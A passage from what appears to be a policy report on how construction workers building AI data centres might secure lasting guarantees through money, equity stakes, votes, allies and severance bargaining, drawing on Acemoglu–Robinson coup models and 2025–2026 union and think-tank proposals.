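| 11 | 206 | none |

Builders with eleven years of work ahead of them could therefore do without a guarantee, at least as far as money is concerned.

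An imperfect guarantee can still be useful, but its value falls quickly as it gets weaker. Payments that begin in the third year must be about 17.7 a year forever to be worth 143 today. If the owner has a 10% chance each year of permanently escaping the obligation, those payments are worth only about 68. The guarantee's value therefore depends heavily on who would enforce it once nobody needs the builders.

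### Money and shares

Builders who are paid in advance have nothing to enforce later, but the owner can raise only 30 a year. The owner could borrow the remaining 143 against the plant's future earnings and pay the builders at once, which would shift the risk of not being repaid to the lender. Lenders may be better able to collect than builders, since the owner may want to borrow again. But they would also doubt that a ruler who controlled the courts would repay them, which may be why the owner can't raise more than 30.

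The owner also worries that builders paid in full on the first day might not finish. A third party could hold the money and release it in stages, if both sides trusted that party.

Some communities are already trying to get more before construction starts. A company that wanted to build a 2,100-acre data centre in Maryland promised a record $110 million for local schools and amenities, but local politicians still put the plans on hold, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Rob Bair, who heads Pennsylvania's building trades council, told reporters that communities should work out what they need and ask the companies for it (Fortune, 2026). A town that collects the money before it issues the permit doesn't have to rely on the company to keep its promise.

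Money is imperfect protection against a ruler because governments can tax it, inflate it away or confiscate it. Builders who took cash for making their own work unnecessary would be giving up leverage that is hard to seize.

Ownership shares can overcome the 30-a-year limit because the money for them comes from the plant's later earnings. If the plant earns 50 a year from the third year on, a stake of about 35% would supply the missing 17.7. Courts and company law would enforce the stake, and an owner trying to cheat the builders might have to weaken rules that also protect other investors, who would have a reason to object. This makes shares stronger than a bare promise. The builders would still need votes or legal protection against an owner who stopped paying dividends.

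Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar case for redistributing assets. They assume that a more equal distribution of land or education is permanent, whereas taxes can change every year. But they warn that an elite that sees such a reform coming has a reason to act first. They give Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as cases where the expectation of radical reform may have made a coup more likely.

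Shares could also go to the public. In *Building a Pro-Worker AI Innovation Strategy* (2025), the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, calls for state investment bodies to prefer equity stakes to loans and to attach job-quality conditions to public support. In April, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, called for a sovereign AI fund to share the gains (IPPR, 2026). A public fund would include people who never had any leverage, such as pensioners, but it would depend on governments continuing to run it for their citizens.

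### The vote

Voting rights have an advantage over money because they let people respond to things they didn't foresee. Builders can't list every future misuse of a data centre in a contract, but if they have a vote, they can object when one happens. In the model, the vote is credible because it changes who decides, so protection doesn't depend on anyone remembering the original promise.

Protection won through temporary leverage isn't always permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson contrast Britain, which extended the vote in stages between 1832 and 1928 without going back, with Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and coups ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. In their model, the cost of a coup protects democracy, because a coup disrupts the economy and destroys part of everyone's income.

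Automation could reduce that cost, although the model doesn't include this effect. Suppose that the rich earn 100 a year and democracy costs them 5 a year in taxes. Escaping those taxes permanently is worth 50 to them. If a coup would cost them 60 because strikes and chaos would stop the economy, they have no reason to attempt one. If machines kept working and the coup cost only 10, they would gain from it. Voters could still prevent it by cutting the tax to less than 1, but their votes would then bring them less than a fifth as much as before.

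The model also assumes that a coup always succeeds if enough of the elite take part. Kapp's coup failed because officials and workers refused to cooperate. An automated power base would make the assumption more realistic.

Most of the builders in this report's examples from Germany, South Korea and the United States could already vote. Their task would be to keep elections meaningful, for instance by insisting on laws about who may command automated police before anyone buys the machines. These laws would depend on judges, inspectors or soldiers who could still refuse an order to ignore the law.

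### Allies who are still needed

Operators keep their leverage after the builders leave, because the owner has already spent the money on the plant and they can demand concessions to run it. They could strike on the builders' behalf, but they would give up wages for people who could no longer do anything for them in return. This is another commitment problem, now between two groups of workers. Even within one company, Samsung, staff fell out over bonuses within weeks.

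Builders and operators could tie their interests together more tightly. If they shared one pension fund, an owner couldn't cut the builders' pensions without cutting the operators' too. Builders could also become operators, but a finished data centre has far fewer jobs than its construction site. US law also bars most unions from striking to pressure a company other than their own employer.

Ben Carroll, an organiser with the Southern Workers Assembly, proposed a different alliance in Jacobin (2026). Three companies make more than 75% of the world's gas turbines, and their main American plants, in Greenville, Charlotte and Savannah, employ roughly 4,500 people. Orders run into 2030. Carroll wants activists to take jobs there, build workplace committees and back demands over AI, the climate and the distribution of profits, possibly as part of a general strike planned for May 2028. Turbine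 makers, like construction crews, do one-time work, but a backlog of several years gives them longer to bargain than a crew on a single site. They have not yet organised on anything like this scale, and a stoppage would also delay turbines for ordinary power stations.

Rival elites can also be useful allies, as they were for Kennecott when it got compensation for its Chilean mines. A competing company, an opposition party or a foreign government may enforce a bargain for its own reasons, but only while it remains a rival and finds the builders useful. German unions rescued their government in 1920, but it stopped finding them useful once the danger had passed.

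American building unions are choosing between possible allies. Their national federation signed agreements this year with OpenAI, Meta and BlackRock to fund apprenticeships and increase union hiring. Officials in turn encourage members to attend county hearings in their work clothes. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) describes another partnership between electricians, plumbers, OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight construction bans.

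Stephen Lerner, who has organised workers for 50 years, argues that unions should instead join the opponents of data centres. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), Lerner says that about 80% of American construction workers were in unions at the end of the Second World War and 11% are now. Master contracts, which covered most unionised work, gave way to project labour agreements, which set terms for a single project. Union members moved to the well-paid projects, such as the Washington Metro in the 1970s and 1980s, and non-union firms took over much of the rest. Project agreements protect workers only temporarily, since they expire when construction ends.

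Opponents of data centres currently have plenty of power. Labor Notes reports that 45 of 46 local ballot measures to restrict data centres passed in November, and that five states have suspended approvals. Don Slaiman of the electricians' union argued in August that if unions simply say no, the jobs will move to states with weaker unions. His argument becomes less convincing as more places refuse, but the opponents' leverage also depends largely on one-time permits. Unless they win laws that govern how the centres operate, they could lose their influence at about the same time as the builders lose theirs.

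### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The TUC's *Workers actually have significant leverage on AI right now* (2026) argues that workers have a "window of leverage" because companies need their knowledge to make AI useful and governments need their votes. It calls on workers to act early, using this leverage to negotiate over how employers introduce AI and to secure a share of the gains. The argument about knowledge depends on companies still having trouble adopting AI, so the window may close as the systems improve.

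IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes the most far-reaching changes to institutions. It would require employers to disclose their use of AI and consult or even negotiate with workers about it. It also proposes workers on company boards, a levy to pay for training and representation, and benefits that people keep when they change jobs. In a survey IPPR (2026) published with the report in May, half of workers said they had no say in decisions about AI at work.

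These measures would help people who still have jobs. A workforce seat on the board means less when only a dozen workers remain, and a per-worker levy would raise less money with every job that disappeared. In the United States, the Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* recommends stronger bargaining rights, including bargaining for whole sectors. Sector-wide bargaining would help builders who move from site to site, but it has the same limit.

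In *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Oxford researchers Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a tax that would grow as AI replaced people. AI companies would owe a surcharge, for example 10%, on what they charge final customers for processing text, and cloud companies would check the amounts. The researchers want governments to pass the tax while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens. But a state that lived on this tax would need its citizens' work less, much like the oil states the paper cites as a warning. The money would protect citizens only if they kept control over how the government spent it.

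People whose one-time contribution is information, such as writers, researchers and technicians who demonstrate repairs, lose their leverage once a company has copied what they know. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes that they pool their data and negotiate jointly through trusted organisations. The terms could restrict what companies later do with their AI systems, which construction unions have hardly begun to ask for. Competition law may treat such a pool as a cartel, so the paper calls for governments to grant an exemption. A company that already had the data could also ignore the restrictions unless someone could inspect its systems.

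*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) addresses broken promises at ordinary workplaces. It recommends agreements that continue after an employer has installed a system, with both sides checking whether promised transfers to new jobs happened. It notes that workers have little recourse under purely voluntary programmes if managers change their minds.

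Labor Notes' *Labor's Answer to A.I.?* describes how workers at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter won a four-day week in 2021, when workers were scarce and management was sympathetic. By 2025 conditions had turned against them, and they went on strike for 42 days to defend it. The agreement outlived the good conditions, but the workers needed some leverage to protect it. Builders who had left the site could not have defended an agreement this way, because they would have had no labor to withhold.

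### Why builders seldom ask for guarantees

Bargaining models usually treat each side as a single person. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every poor person who joins a revolution gains from it personally, so nobody has a reason to stay at home. In Acemoglu's later *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (2026), citizens' ability to act together changes over time, and this creates the commitment problem. In that version, builders could lose their leverage if their union broke up, even while their work was still essential.

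Builders find it hard to stay together during a strike. Suppose the missing guarantee is worth $143 million to 9,000 builders, or about $16,000 each, and winning it takes a strike that costs each of them $8,000 in wages. Everyone would gain if they all joined. But if one builder's participation raises the chance of success by one in a thousand, striking gains her an expected $16 and costs her $8,000, so she would do better to keep working and hope the others win. Unions get around this with strike pay, friendship and social pressure, but around two-thirds of American data centre construction is non-union, according to a survey cited in Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

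The people who would benefit most may also work in other occupations. The same Jacobin article points out that data centres create jobs for one group while AI threatens those of another. An electrician who held out for protection against automation might lose wages to protect an accountant's job.

Construction workers also think about their next job. In Maine, building unions withdrew their support for a bill to study restrictions on data centres after legislators added a temporary ban. Their leader objected to politicians who dismissed the jobs as temporary, saying in E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* that construction "is about a string of temporary jobs". Workers who have always found another site have little reason to bargain as if this one were their last.

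Builders often don't know what the finished machines will do, so they bargain over the work itself. Electricians told Labor Notes about 58-hour weeks and sites with almost nobody to train apprentices, though many also worried about their electricity bills and their unions' reputation.

### Demands that speed up automation

Asking for protection early can give the owner a reason to need people less, as in the dispute over mixing concrete on Samsung's building sites. American technology companies are also increasing the supply of builders, with a training academy for skilled trades at Meta and $50 million from Google for similar training (*Some Electricians Think Building Data Centers Is for Sellouts*). The companies are short of workers and would probably do this even if nobody asked for protection, but having more trained electricians also makes each one easier to replace.

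Severance pay can protect workers better than a raise because it makes replacing them less profitable. Suppose that a task costs 10 when a person does it and 7 when a machine does, so automating it saves 3. A raise that takes the cost of the worker to 12 increases the saving to 5, while severance pay of 2 for each automated task reduces it to 1. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) uses this reasoning in a model of competing firms and finds that bargained severance pay lowers the rate of automation. Severance is also easier to enforce than a lifelong income, because the owner has to pay it when the workers are replaced, while they are still on site.

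An owner could avoid paying severance by automating before the agreement took effect, much as elites have staged coups ahead of reform. It could also hire fewer people from the start.

Paying operators a permanent premium could give the owner a reason to replace them. Powell describes states that go to war because maintaining their defences forever would cost more than removing the threat once. An owner might likewise decide that a one-time investment in robots would cost less than paying the premium every year. At a discount factor of 0.9, avoiding an extra 20 a year forever would justify spending up to 200.

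Waiting to bargain is also risky. Builders' leverage peaks just before a plant opens, but a pension fund or a law can take years to set up, and many of the trades will have left the site by then.
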